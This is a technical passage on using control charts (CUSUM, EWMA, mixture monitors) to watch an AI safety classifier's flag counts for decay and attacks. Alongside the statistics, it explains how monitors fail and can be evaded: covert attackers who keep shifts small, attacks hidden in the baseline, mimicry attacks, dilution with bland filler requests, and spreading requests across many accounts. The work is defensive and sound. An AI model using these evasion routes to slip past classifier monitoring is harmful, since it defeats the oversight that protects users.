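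Laney's limits can be wrong when traffic volume changes a lot. The correction multiplies the chance variation by a constant, but real differences between days don't shrink as traffic grows. In the running example, the limits would be 30% too wide on a day with 500,000 requests and 26% too narrow on a day with two million. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (Goedhart and Woodall, 2021) proposes limits that allow for changes in both the rate and the volume. A rough version adds the variances, as in the calculation above, using each day's own n.

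Moving ranges can also understate the spread when neighbouring days resemble each other. A rate that drifts over several weeks changes little from one day to the next, so the moving ranges mostly reflect noise. Mohammed and Laney, in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, note that σz can fall below 1 in such data. They also caution against adjusting limits without investigating what causes the extra variation. Their advice matters more for a safety classifier than for a hospital, because an attacker may be causing the variation, and the correction would then widen the limits to accommodate the attack.

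### Predicting the rhythms

Some of the extra variation is predictable, and the defender can remove it instead of widening the limits. Suppose the service in the running example averages 5,187 flags on weekdays and 4,849 on weekend days. This weekly cycle accounts for all of the 3% variation. (Laney's method would give a σz of only about 1.9 here, because the level changes twice a week.) With separate centre lines for weekdays and weekends, the standard deviation falls back to about 71, and total failure again produces a fall of 1.3 standard deviations.

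Services with more complicated rhythms need a statistical model that predicts the flag rate from the hour, the day of the week, holidays and perhaps the mix of products. The defender then charts the residuals, meaning the observed values minus the predictions. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend splitting the baseline in two, fitting the model on the earlier part and using the later part to compute residuals and set limits. A model fits the data it was built on better than it fits new data, so limits from the earlier part would be too narrow.

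Events unrelated to the calendar, such as a popular news story, can also raise the flag rate for several days, so a high count today makes a high count tomorrow more likely. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and the usual remedy is to include the previous day's count in the prediction.

Charting residuals weakens the signal from a lasting change. Suppose the model adds half of yesterday's deviation from the baseline to today's prediction. If the classifier stops catching attacks and the daily count falls by 90, the residual is −90 on the first day but only −45 on each day after that, because the model's prediction has fallen by 45. The residuals are also less noisy than the raw counts, but not always by enough to compensate.

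Complicated models can also be hard for staff to use. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory with autocorrelated measurements, where ordinary control charts would have stopped production far too often. The factory still didn't want a time-series model because its staff needed simple rules for when to stop. A defender might reasonably start with separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and add more only if the residuals still show a pattern.

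Yearly patterns are harder to identify because a defender with three months of data can't tell the start of summer from a lasting trend. Few classifier versions are likely to stay in service through the same season twice.

### Testing the limits

Before relying on the limits, the defender should apply them to quiet days held back from the baseline. With 60 such days and correct limits, the chance of no alarm is 85%. With the p-chart limits and 3% variation, about 12 of the 60 days would raise an alarm. The test is good at exposing a mistake of that size, but it can't confirm a rate of one false alarm in 370 days, since 60 days without an alarm are also compatible with a rate of one in 20.

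The held-back days should resemble the traffic that the chart will monitor. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a drift detector raised alarms on 29 of 45 fault-free datasets. Its baseline came from one level of demand, while much of the test data came from others. The paper argues that the detector correctly signalled this mismatch, so the alarms were not false in the usual sense. Mixed traffic can cause similar trouble. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) found 5.4 times as many false alarms on mixed traffic until the thresholds were reset.

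Setting control limits at three standard deviations is only a convention. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing the rate of false alarms by weighing their consequences against those of missing a change. A team willing to investigate one false alarm every 90 days could set limits at about 2.5 standard deviations. If the counts are strongly skewed, percentiles of the baseline data give better limits than any multiple of the standard deviation.

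### Errors from short baselines

Textbooks generally recommend at least 20 or 25 baseline periods. This is enough to start a chart but not to know how often it will raise false alarms. A standard deviation estimated from 25 independent days is typically wrong by about 15%. If the estimate is 15% too low, false alarms come about every 93 days. If it is 15% too high, they come about every five years, but the chart is slower to detect real changes.

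*A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* measured this effect by simulating thousands of baselines for a process with a 5% defect rate and 300 items per sample. With perfectly known limits, the average run length would be 366 periods.

| Chart | Baseline periods | Average run length, averaged over baselines | Standard deviation between baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart | 50 | 336 | 128 |
| p-chart | 1,000 | 363 | 25 |
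| p′ chart | 5,000 | 358 | 35 |

The p′ chart needs more data because it estimates the spread as well as the centre. On a daily chart, 1,000 periods is almost three years and 5,000 is almost 14. Hourly points accumulate faster, but neighbouring hours share users and news stories, so 1,000 hours contain much less information than 1,000 independent periods.

The average run length over many possible baselines can also be misleading. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up. This can happen because a few baselines produce very wide limits, and their very long run lengths pull up the average, while many others produce limits that are too narrow.

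The review describes the alternative of choosing limits so that most possible baselines would give an acceptable run length. For a 90% chance of at least 370 days between false alarms, a defender with 60 independent baseline days would need limits at about 3.4 estimated standard deviations, ignoring error in the centre line. These wider limits make the chart less sensitive. A defender could instead use ordinary limits, treat early alarms with some suspicion and recompute the limits once more quiet data is available. Recomputing them continually is riskier because a slow attacker can gradually shift the limits, as Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt found in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

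### Charts for rare flags

Some classifiers flag very little, such as one that detects only requests about a particular kind of weapon. If a classifier averages two flags a day, the lower limit on its daily p-chart is below zero, so the flag rate can't cross it even if the classifier fails completely. The lower limit is above zero only when the expected number of flags is more than about nine.

A better choice is to chart the time between flags. At two flags a day, the average gap is 12 hours. If flags occur independently at a constant rate, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few long ones. A gap has only a 0.135% chance of exceeding 79 hours, the same chance that a normally distributed point has of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit. The defender can therefore raise an alarm after 79 hours without a flag. The matching lower limit is under a minute,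 so one short gap is weak evidence of an attack, and the defender has to look at several gaps together. Counting requests between flags, rather than hours, keeps low overnight traffic from looking like a failure.

Zwetsloot and colleagues warn against the common shortcut of transforming the gaps so that their distribution looks like a bell curve. One widely recommended transformation makes it exceptionally hard to detect gaps getting shorter, which an increase in attacks would cause. Short baselines are a problem here too. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) found that the run length approached the intended 370 only as the baseline grew, and at two flags a day, a 60-day baseline provides only 120 gaps.

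### Attacks during the baseline period

Suppose the service in the running example has 3% variation and an attacker added 500 flags a day on ten of the 60 baseline days. The centre rises by 83 flags. The ordinary standard deviation of the daily counts rises from 168 to about 251, so if the defender uses it to set the limits, the upper limit moves from 5,595 to about 5,927. If the attacker later returns with the same volume, the chance of an alarm on any one day is about 2%, compared with 49% for limits from clean data.

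If the ten days were consecutive, moving ranges reduce the damage because the level jumped only twice. Laney's method would put the upper limit near 5,707, with about a 24% chance of an alarm.

Plotting the baseline in time order will often reveal an attack that started or stopped during the baseline period. An attack that ran at a steady volume throughout is harder to find because it looks like part of the normal level. The count would fall when the attacker left, so the first alarm might come at the end of the attack. A seasonal model can hide an attack in a similar way, since a campaign that runs every Tuesday becomes part of the expected count for Tuesdays.

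Several checks can expose a steady attack:

- **Flags by account.** The defender lists the accounts with the most flags, reviews a sample of their requests and recomputes the limits without any that prove malicious. A large change in the limits means that a few accounts shaped the baseline. An attacker who spreads requests over thousands of accounts can pass this check.
- **Comparison with other traffic.** The same classifier version may run in another region or product, or the defender may be able to run it on stored traffic from an earlier month. A difference in the flag rate needs an explanation, although it may only reflect different users.
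- **Labels on a random sample.** People or a stronger model label some of the baseline traffic, including requests that passed. At a prevalence of 0.01%, even 10,000 labels would contain only about one attack, so this works best for large attacks.
- **Later knowledge.** When the company discovers a new attack method or bans a group of accounts, it can search the stored baseline traffic for the same wording or accounts, then recompute the limits.

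Attacks that the classifier missed leave the limits almost unchanged, so the baseline can look normal even if the classifier was already failing.

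## Choosing a chart

A defender with a baseline and a standard deviation still needs a rule for when a daily count should trigger an alarm. A chart with three-sigma limits tests each day's count separately. This is enough to detect an outage, but a count that falls by only 90 flags a day can stay inside the limits for weeks. Other charts combine evidence from several days.

The formulas below use a standardised count, y = (flags − 5,090) / 71, which is the number of standard deviations between a day's count and the baseline.

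### The Shewhart chart with run rules

A Shewhart chart has no update rule, because it carries nothing over from one day to the next. The defender computes y each day and raises an alarm if it is above 3 or below −3. Run rules add alarms for patterns that rarely occur by chance. Common ones are:

- nine days in a row on the same side of the centre line;
- six days in a row that keep rising or keep falling;
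- two out of three days more than two standard deviations from the centre, on the same side;
- four out of five days more than one standard deviation from the centre, on the same side.

These rules detect small changes sooner but raise more false alarms. In the running example, adding only the nine-day rule cuts the average time to an alarm after detection fails completely from about 25 days to 11. False alarms then come every 217 days instead of every 370, and each further rule shortens that interval. For this reason *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends other charts for live monitoring, although it finds run rules helpful for working out what went wrong in baseline data.

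### EWMA

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots an average that gives recent days the most weight. It starts at zero, and the defender updates it each day:

z = λy + (1 − λ) × (yesterday's z)

The chart raises an alarm when |z| exceeds L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The defender chooses λ, which sets how quickly the chart discounts old data, and L, which sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart, and smaller values of λ are better for detecting smaller changes.

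The textbook chapter uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, which puts the limits 0.98 standard deviations from the mean. In the running example, the chart signals an alarm when the weighted average is below about 5,020 flags or above about 5,159. If the classifier stops catching attacks, the average falls towards 5,000 and, ignoring noise, passes the lower limit on the seventh day. If the flag rate also varies by 3% between days, the lower limit moves down to about 4,925. The average then settles inside the limits, and the chart signals an alarm only after a run of unusually low days.

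### CUSUM

A CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up deviations. The defender keeps one sum for falls and one for rises:

lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − y − k)

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + y − k)

An alarm sounds when either sum passes a threshold, h. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures (Bourazas, 2026), explains that the chart needs the constant k, the allowance, because a plain sum of deviations wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero, and the reset at zero discards old evidence that the process was normal.

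The usual allowance is half the shift the defender wants to detect. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which gives an allowance of 36 flags and a threshold of 356 in the running example. The table shows an invented week after a total failure, when the count averages about 5,000.

| Day | Flags | Shortfall from 5,090 | Shortfall minus allowance | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,010 | 80 | 44 | 44 |
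| 2 | 4,930 | 160 | 124 | 168 |
| 3 | 5,075 | 15 | −21 | 147 |
| 4 | 4,985 | 105 | 69 | 216 |
| 5 | 5,040 | 50 | 14 | 230 |
| 6 | 4,955 | 135 | 99 | 329 |
| 7 | 4,995 | 95 | 59 | 388 (alarm) |

Every count is well inside the Shewhart limits of 4,877 and 5,303. The best estimate of when the change began is the day after the sum was last at zero. Here that is day 1, so the defender would look at what the company released around then. The new level is roughly the baseline minus the allowance, minus the sum divided by the number of days it has been above zero. That gives 5,090 − 36 − 388/7, or about 4,999 flags.

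After a repair, the defender can start both cumulative sums at half the threshold so that the chart signals sooner if the repair didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms falls only from 465 periods to 430.

### CUSUM for individual verdicts

A CUSUM can also run on single requests, each of which the classifier either flags or passes. The defender specifies the normal flag rate, f₀, and the rate after the change to be detected, f₁. Each request then adds one of two amounts to the sum:

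- log(f₁/f₀) if the classifier flags it;
- log((1 − f₁)/(1 − f₀)) if the classifier passes it.

Both are log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the verdict is at the new rate than at the old one. The sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative.

To detect a fall in the flag rate from 0.509% to 0.500%, the chart subtracts 0.0178 from a running sum for each flag and adds 0.00009 for each passed request. These amounts total about −0.8 over a normal day and about +0.8 over a day after a total failure. The sum rises on days with fewer than about 5,044 flags, which is halfway between the old and new averages. The chart is therefore very close to a daily CUSUM with an allowance of half the shift, except that it can raise an alarm at any hour. It assumes that requests are independent, so it counts a burst of similar requests from one user as many separate pieces of evidence.

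According to *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026), the first major field use of this chart was in surgery, to detect whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die at an unacceptably high rate. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses it to detect when a previously accurate company hosting AI models gets worse. In this use, the expected detection delay grows with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

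### What "optimal" means

Any chart can detect changes sooner if the defender accepts more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden considered all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least some number γ, and asked which has the shortest average delay in the worst case. The worst case covers every possible time of the change and every possible history before it. Lorden showed that, for large γ, the best achievable delay is about

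log γ / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. For a total failure in the running example, D is about 0.8 a day. Making false alarms ten times rarer would therefore add only about three days to the delay.

In 1986 George Moustakides proved that a CUSUM built from log-likelihood ratios achieves Lorden's minimum exactly, for small γ as well as large. The proof assumes independent observations and a single lasting change. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, stress that it also requires knowing the exact distributions before and after the change, and that a CUSUM performs worse when either assumed distribution is wrong.

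For bell-shaped data with a known spread, the theorem implies that the best allowance for a shift of δ standard deviations is k = δ/2. Bourazas points out that a Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with an allowance of 3 and a threshold of zero. The Shewhart chart is therefore optimal for a shift of six standard deviations, or about 430 flags a day in the running example.

A modest error in the allowance has little effect on detection time. Total failure is a shift of 1.26 standard deviations. A CUSUM with the standard allowance of 0.5 detects that shift in 7.2 days on average, compared with 7.0 days for one tuned to exactly that shift with the same false-alarm rate.

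### Why the theorem doesn't cover an adaptive attacker

Lorden's criterion assumes that the change starts at the worst moment for the defender, so it already covers an attacker who chooses when to start. But it treats the size of the change as fixed, and an adaptive attacker can choose the size after learning or guessing the alarm rule. It also assumes that the change lasts, while the attacker can stop before the CUSUM reaches its threshold. The CUSUM is still the best detector of the change it was designed for, but the attacker has no reason to make that change.

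*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyzes an attacker who knows γ. As the defender raises γ to make false alarms rarer, this attacker makes the change smaller, in proportion to 1/√γ for a shift in the average. The shortest possible detection delay then grows in proportion to γ instead of log γ. Making false alarms ten times rarer multiplies the delay by ten, whereas a fixed change would take only a few extra days to detect. The proof covers large γ and a small, constant change, so it shows how the delay grows but not, by itself, how many attacks would get through.

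An attacker whose requests all pass leaves the flags unchanged, so D is zero and no rule for charting flags can help.

Moustakides's proof that CUSUM minimises delay can easily be cited for cases it doesn't cover. *SafeDream* (2026) cites it to justify using CUSUM in a detector that adds up risk scores over a conversation to identify attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. But attackers control how quickly a conversation escalates, and the detector's scores are not likelihood ratios between two known distributions, so the proof doesn't cover this detector. It may still work well, but that would have to be tested by experiment.

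### Monitoring for a change of unknown size

Wang and Xie describe several ways to detect a change when the defender doesn't know its size. One is to run several CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different size. Another, adaptive CUSUM, estimates the new level as data arrives. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) develops this approach for cases where the baseline is known but the distribution after the change is not. A third method searches all possible starting times and sizes for the most likely combination. This takes more computation as data accumulates, unless the defender limits how far back the search goes.

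A mixture likelihood-ratio monitor averages over possible sizes instead. To monitor for a fall, the defender does the following:

1. Choose several sizes of fall, in standard deviations, and give each an equal weight.
2. Each day, for each size d, compute the likelihood ratio exp(−dy − d²/2). This is how much more probable the day's count is if the level has fallen by d.
3. For each size, multiply the daily ratios together. The average of these products is M.
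4. Raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is a small probability.

M behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin and bets each day that the level has fallen, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. When the odds are fair, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality, 1939). With α at 5%, the alarm threshold is 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitor runs and however often the defender checks it. A daily Shewhart chart has about a 63% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

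In this simple form, the monitor is slow to detect late changes. Each quiet day tends to shrink the products, so after a quiet year M is close to zero and takes a long time to recover. The defender therefore needs to start a new bet every day, and there are two ways to do this, each with a drawback.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add a whole new coin each day. For each size of fall, the update is

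M = (yesterday's M + 1) × today's likelihood ratio

and the defender averages the results across sizes. They call such a score an e-detector. Its defining property is that, while nothing has changed, its expected value at the moment the defender stops is no more than the expected number of days elapsed. If the defender stops when M reaches 370, the expected number of days must therefore be at least 370. An average of e-detectors keeps this property, but taking the largest of them generally does not.

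*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) instead divides a single coin among all future days, giving day t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)). This keeps the stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the shares soon become tiny. If a defender applied these shares to the running example with α at 5% and a known size of fall, a total failure on day 30 would take roughly 12 days to detect, and one on day 365 would take more than 18. Shin and colleagues note that this delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change and has no upper bound.

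The choice between these guarantees matters because a chart with a long average run length can still have a high chance of an early false alarm. A chart that raised its first false alarm on day 1 half the time, and on day 739 otherwise, would have an average run length of 370 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes this point and adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by fixed times.

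Both guarantees describe what happens before anything changes, so an attack can't invalidate them after it begins, but a wrong baseline can. In Leong's tests on safety classifiers, the formal guarantee did not apply to one monitor because its baseline mean was estimated from 500 scores, and Ville's inequality requires the true mean. Leong also found that differences in baseline information explained why this monitor seemed to beat a test on a sliding window of recent scores when only a little of the traffic had changed.

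Shin and colleagues offer a partial remedy for yes-or-no data. Their method lets the normal rate vary between observations and depend on the past, provided that it never crosses a limit the defender sets in advance. To detect decay, the defender would set a floor for the normal flag rate. But if that rate ordinarily varies by 3% between days, a floor that it almost never crosses must be at least 6% below the average, at about 4,780 flags. Total failure lowers the average only to 5,000, so the monitor would usually treat it as normal. The false-alarm guarantee would hold, but the monitor would be nearly useless for detecting decay unless the defender could first predict and remove most of the variation.

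Newer methods do not need a known baseline. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that allows the distributions before and after the change to be unknown. Farran's monitor ranks each new value among all earlier ones and checks for a change in the pattern of ranks. It needs no clean starting period, but after a lasting change the new values gradually become part of the comparison, so the monitor has to detect the change before the signal fades.

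### Delays in the running example

The statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation to the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM:

(exp(2mb) − 2mb − 1) / (2m²), where m = k − δ and b = h + 1.166

Here δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations, in the direction the chart monitors. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no shift, the formula gives one false alarm every 938 days. A chart with both an upper and a lower sum has twice as many false alarms, or one every 469 days, close to the textbook chapter's more exact 465. After a total failure, δ is 1.26, so m is −0.76 and the formula gives 7.2 days to an alarm.

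The table compares this CUSUM with a Shewhart chart and a mixture monitor. The mixture monitor is the daily-coin version with a threshold of 370, and it gives equal weight to the four sizes of fall in the table. Its delays are upper bounds from a formula by Shin and colleagues, so actual delays would be shorter.

| Event | Size of fall (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM | Mixture monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
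| Detection fails completely, independent flags | 1.26 | 25 days | 7 days | at most 13 days |
| Detection rate halves, independent flags | 0.63 | 110 days | 24 days | at most 48 days |
| Detection fails completely, 3% variation | 0.53 | 140 days | 33 days | at most 66 days |
| Detection rate halves, 3% variation | 0.27 | 270 days | 126 days | at most 262 days |
| Nothing changes (false alarm) | 0 | 370 days | 469 days | at least 370 days |

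The CUSUM detects failures much faster than the Shewhart chart in every case, even though it raises fewer false alarms. With independent flags, about 700 attacks get through before it detects a total failure, compared with 2,500 on the Shewhart chart. With 3% variation, the figures are 3,300 and 14,000. The improvement is large, but a classifier could still catch nothing for a month before the CUSUM detects the failure.

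An EWMA would do about as well as the CUSUM. The textbook chapter gives both an average delay of 10.4 periods for a shift of one standard deviation, and for half a standard deviation it gives 40 for the EWMA and 38 for the CUSUM. The order reverses for large shifts, and at three standard deviations the Shewhart chart takes 2.0 periods, the EWMA 2.4 and the CUSUM 2.6.

These figures depend on independent days and a correct baseline, and charts that accumulate evidence are especially sensitive to both. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm every 200 periods gives one every 38 periods if half of each period's deviation carries over to the next. Changing traffic volumes also alter the false-alarm rate. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) recommends using simulation to set a new threshold for each period, so that the chance of a false alarm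 stays constant.

### Which chart to use

A Shewhart chart is the best choice for sudden, large changes, such as an outage or a mass-probing campaign. It is simple, and an hourly version can raise an alarm the same day. A CUSUM or an EWMA is far better for small changes that last. The defender can reasonably run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM together. If the defender widens the Shewhart limits to 3.5 standard deviations, the pair would raise a false alarm about once every 385 days, no more often than an ordinary Shewhart chart alone.

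A mixture monitor makes sense when the possible changes vary widely in size, or when the defender needs a provable false-alarm guarantee. It is also easier to justify to an outside reviewer, because its threshold follows directly from the guarantee. The defender doesn't have to guess a single size of change, but an adaptive attacker can still choose a change too small for any of these charts to detect quickly.

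Any chart the defender chooses needs a lower side as well as an upper one. Blocked attacks raise the flag count, so a team concerned about attacks may monitor only for rises. But detector decay lowers the count, which makes an upper-side alarm even less likely. In one of Bourazas's examples, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction opposite to the one monitored lengthened a one-sided CUSUM's average time to an alarm from 200 periods to about 970. In the running example, an upper-side CUSUM would practically never raise an alarm after a total failure.

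The two sides can have different thresholds. With 3% variation, reducing the lower threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the average wait for an alarm after a total failure from 33 days to 24, but false alarms on that side come every 338 days instead of every 938.

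## Dividing traffic into groups

A CUSUM finds small changes by combining evidence from several days. A defender can also find them by grouping each day's flags by customer or topic, because an attack confined to one group accounts for a larger share of that group's flags than of the total.

### Rational subgroups

Quality engineers call the data behind each point on a control chart a subgroup. In 1931 Shewhart advised choosing subgroups to minimize variation within them and maximize it between them, according to SAS's *Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping* describes a "rational" subgroup as a set of counts or measurements taken close together and under similar conditions, so that probably only common causes affect it. It adds that poor subgrouping is a common reason control charts fail in practice.

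Suppose a machine fills bottles through four nozzles and one nozzle starts to overfill by 4 grams. If every sample contains one bottle from each nozzle, the sample average rises by only 1 gram, whereas a separate chart for the faulty nozzle would show the full 4 grams.

The daily flag count is like the mixed sample, since it adds up flags from every customer, language and topic. JMP's *Overview of the Control Chart Platform* gives a practical test, which is that special causes should be more likely to occur between subgroups than within them. A leaked access key or a badly translated policy affects only part of a day's traffic, so the daily total fails this test. Six groupings do better, each for a different kind of fault:

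- by account, to find one user who keeps sending requests that the classifier blocks;
- by account age, to find a batch of accounts opened for one campaign;
- by customer (a company that gives its own users access to the model), to find a leaked key or a product that attackers have started to exploit;
- by topic, to find a campaign about one subject or a loss of detection for one kind of harm;
- by language, to find attacks that someone has translated;
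- by classifier version, to find a faulty release while two versions run side by side.

### Why small groups are more sensitive

The table shows how far 50 extra flags stand out, depending on where the defender counts them.

| Where the 50 extra flags appear | Usual daily flags | Standard deviation | Size of the change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 3% variation between days | 5,090 | 168 | 0.3 |
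| All traffic, independent flags | 5,090 | 71 | 0.7 |
| A group with 200 flags | 200 | 14 | 3.5 |
| A group with 20 flags | 20 | 4.5 | 11 |
| A group with 20 flags that come in bursts of four | 20 | 8.9 | 5.6 |

The standard deviation of a count of independent flags is roughly the square root of the count. If the defender splits traffic into m equal groups and an attack affects only one, the attack shifts that group's count by √m times as many standard deviations as it shifts the total. With about 255 groups of 20 flags each, that factor is 16.

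Small groups also make the 3% variation between days nearly irrelevant, because 3% of 20 flags is less than one flag. But each group has its own variation, often by a larger percentage. For example, one automated job can double a customer's flags overnight. The defender therefore has to measure each group's variation separately instead of using the figure for total traffic.

Grouping can also reveal detector decay if the true flags are concentrated in particular groups. Suppose that half of the 90 true flags concern one topic, and that this topic produces 200 flags a day in total. If the classifier stops recognising attacks on that topic, the total across all traffic falls by 45 flags, or 0.6 standard deviations. The topic's own count falls by 3.2 standard deviations, and a Shewhart chart of that count would have a more than 50% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

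Separate charts also make an alarm easier to explain. If a security company joins and sends 10,000 requests a day, of which the classifier wrongly flags 2.6%, the total rises by about 260 flags, and the customer charts would show that they all came from one new customer. Separate charts can also make a change easier to detect. If a new classifier version runs on a tenth of traffic and its false-positive rate is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the extra 100 flags are 1.4 standard deviations of the total count but 4.4 standard deviations of that version's count. Comparing the two versions on the same day also removes the effects of news stories and weekends, provided that the service assigns requests to versions at random.

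### What the extra charts cost

Each chart adds its own false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, 250 charts of 20 flags each would together raise about five false alarms a week.

Changes that affect everyone are also hard to see in small groups. If detection fails completely and the true flags are evenly spread, a group of 20 loses about a third of a flag a day, or 0.08 standard deviations, while the total falls by 1.3 standard deviations. Because of the square-root rule, splitting traffic makes concentrated attacks easier to see but widespread ones harder, so the defender still needs the chart of all traffic.

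Combining groupings quickly leaves few flags in each group. Twenty topics, twenty languages and two classifier versions make 800 combinations with an average of six flags each, which is too few for a lower control limit above zero. It is usually better to chart topics, languages and versions separately and look at combinations only after an alarm.

Dividing traffic by account is the extreme case. If the million requests came evenly from 100,000 accounts, each account would have a flag about once in 20 days. By chance alone, about 125 accounts would have two or more flags on a given day, and about two accounts would have three or more. The real numbers would be higher, because people repeat themselves. With counts this low, a separate control chart for each account makes little sense. A fixed rule, such as reviewing every account with three flags in a day, serves the same purpose.

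### Attacks that look like normal activity

All of this assumes that an attack changes something the defender counts. Security researchers examined that assumption in 2002, when many intrusion detectors learned a program's normal behaviour and raised an alarm at anything unfamiliar.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied a detector called pH, which records a program's requests to the operating system and learns which short sequences are normal. They trained it for two days on a file server handling hundreds of downloads, then chose a published attack script more or less at random. pH detected the original script. They then used a search program to look for a version of the attack made entirely of sequences that pH had learned as normal.

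The search failed at first because three of the attack's steps never occurred in the server's normal activity. Wagner and Soto then reworked the attack to avoid those steps, and the program found a version that did similar harm without producing any unfamiliar sequences. They called this a mimicry attack. Changing the alarm threshold would not have helped, because pH had no unfamiliar sequences to count.

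They acknowledged that the experiment covered only one attack script, one server program and one detector, and that they checked the final sequence against a stricter detector related to pH without running the attack on a live machine. They concluded that the risk exists but said they could not estimate its size.

In *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) identified patterns that an anomaly detector cannot register, then modified common attacks to leave only those traces. The detector missed the attacks while they were happening. Wagner and Soto noted that the two teams used different methods and reached consistent results.

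The closest equivalent for a safety classifier is a harmful request that it fails to flag. The defender can't find that request by dividing the flagged requests into smaller groups.

Wagner and Soto's advice to designers is still useful. They recommended measuring more features of each event and keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, so that an attacker has less room. In their own search, the server's narrow range of normal activity forced them to give up part of the original attack. Grouping traffic has a similar effect. A customer that runs a cooking assistant has a much narrower range of normal requests than the whole service does, so 20 flags about malware would stand out there.

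Some of their assumptions fit language-model traffic poorly. They assumed that an attacker could reconstruct the record of normal behaviour, because the same server software behaves similarly on every machine. But the usual flag count for a customer or a topic depends on other people's private traffic, so an outsider would have to guess it or learn it from an insider. They also assumed that an attacker could easily pad an attack, since nearly every operating-system request could serve as harmless filler. Filler requests to an AI model cost money, leave a record and sometimes trigger false positives.

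### Why anomaly detection was rare in practice

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why working networks rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite extensive research and the success of machine learning in areas such as product recommendations and spam filtering. They thought intrusion detection was a harder problem. Learning methods are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples, but an anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike any it has seen. False alarms take up analysts' time, and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic is also so varied that "normal" is hard to define, and researchers had little realistic data for testing.

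In "Outside the Closed World", Sommer and Paxson emphasized what they called the semantic gap. A detector flags unusual activity, but an analyst still has to find out whether it is malicious.

A safety classifier avoids part of this problem because its developers train it on both harmful and harmless requests, as they would a spam filter, and a written policy defines what it should flag. But a control chart of those flags is an anomaly detector, so it still has the semantic gap. An alarm for one customer shows only that the customer's count is unusual, and most unusual counts will have innocent causes. Grouping narrows the gap a little by giving the investigator a place to start.

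Sommer and Paxson also observed that traffic looks steadier when added up over hours or days. This is a good reason not to divide it too finely, and to begin with a few large groups whose normal behaviour the team understands.

They worried less about deliberate evasion because most attackers at the time were looking for any vulnerable machine, and few would study one network's detector. That is less reassuring for AI companies, since only a few offer the strongest models, and an attacker who wants to use one has to deal with its monitoring.

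### Dilution with harmless requests

An attacker who knows that the defender groups traffic can use dilution, adding harmless requests so that the flagged ones become a smaller share. Suppose an account sends 40 requests and the classifier flags 20. The table shows the effect of adding 4,000 harmless requests from the same account.

| | Requests | Flags | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 40 | 20 | 50% |
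| Ordinary filler, of which the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% | 4,040 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Filler so bland that the classifier flags none of it | 4,040 | 20 | 0.5% |

With bland filler, the account's flag rate matches the average for the whole service, but the account still has 20 flags when it would normally have one every few weeks. An attacker who pays for enough extra requests can make the flag rate as low as they want, but those requests can't remove flags that have already occurred, and ordinary filler adds more.

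The count keeps this advantage only if the defender compares it with a fixed expectation, such as the account's own history or the usual count for similar accounts. A p-chart instead calculates the expected count by multiplying today's number of requests by the baseline flag rate. For 4,040 requests, the expected count would be about 21 flags and the upper limit would be 34, so the account with bland filler would look ordinary.

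Counts have the opposite weakness because they rise when legitimate traffic grows. If a customer's traffic doubles, its flags will probably double too, and the chart will raise an alarm although nothing is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let the count trigger the alarm and use the rate and the number of requests to investigate it. A jump from 40 requests to 4,040 is worth investigating by itself.

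Counting flags by topic also takes less work than calculating a rate for each topic, because the defender has to sort only about 5,090 flagged requests a day into topics instead of all one million.

### Spreading across accounts

Counts by account don't help against an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts. If 50 extra flags fall on 50 different accounts, each account gets only one. About 5,000 accounts have at least one flag on a normal day, so another 50 would be no easier to notice than 50 extra flags in the total.

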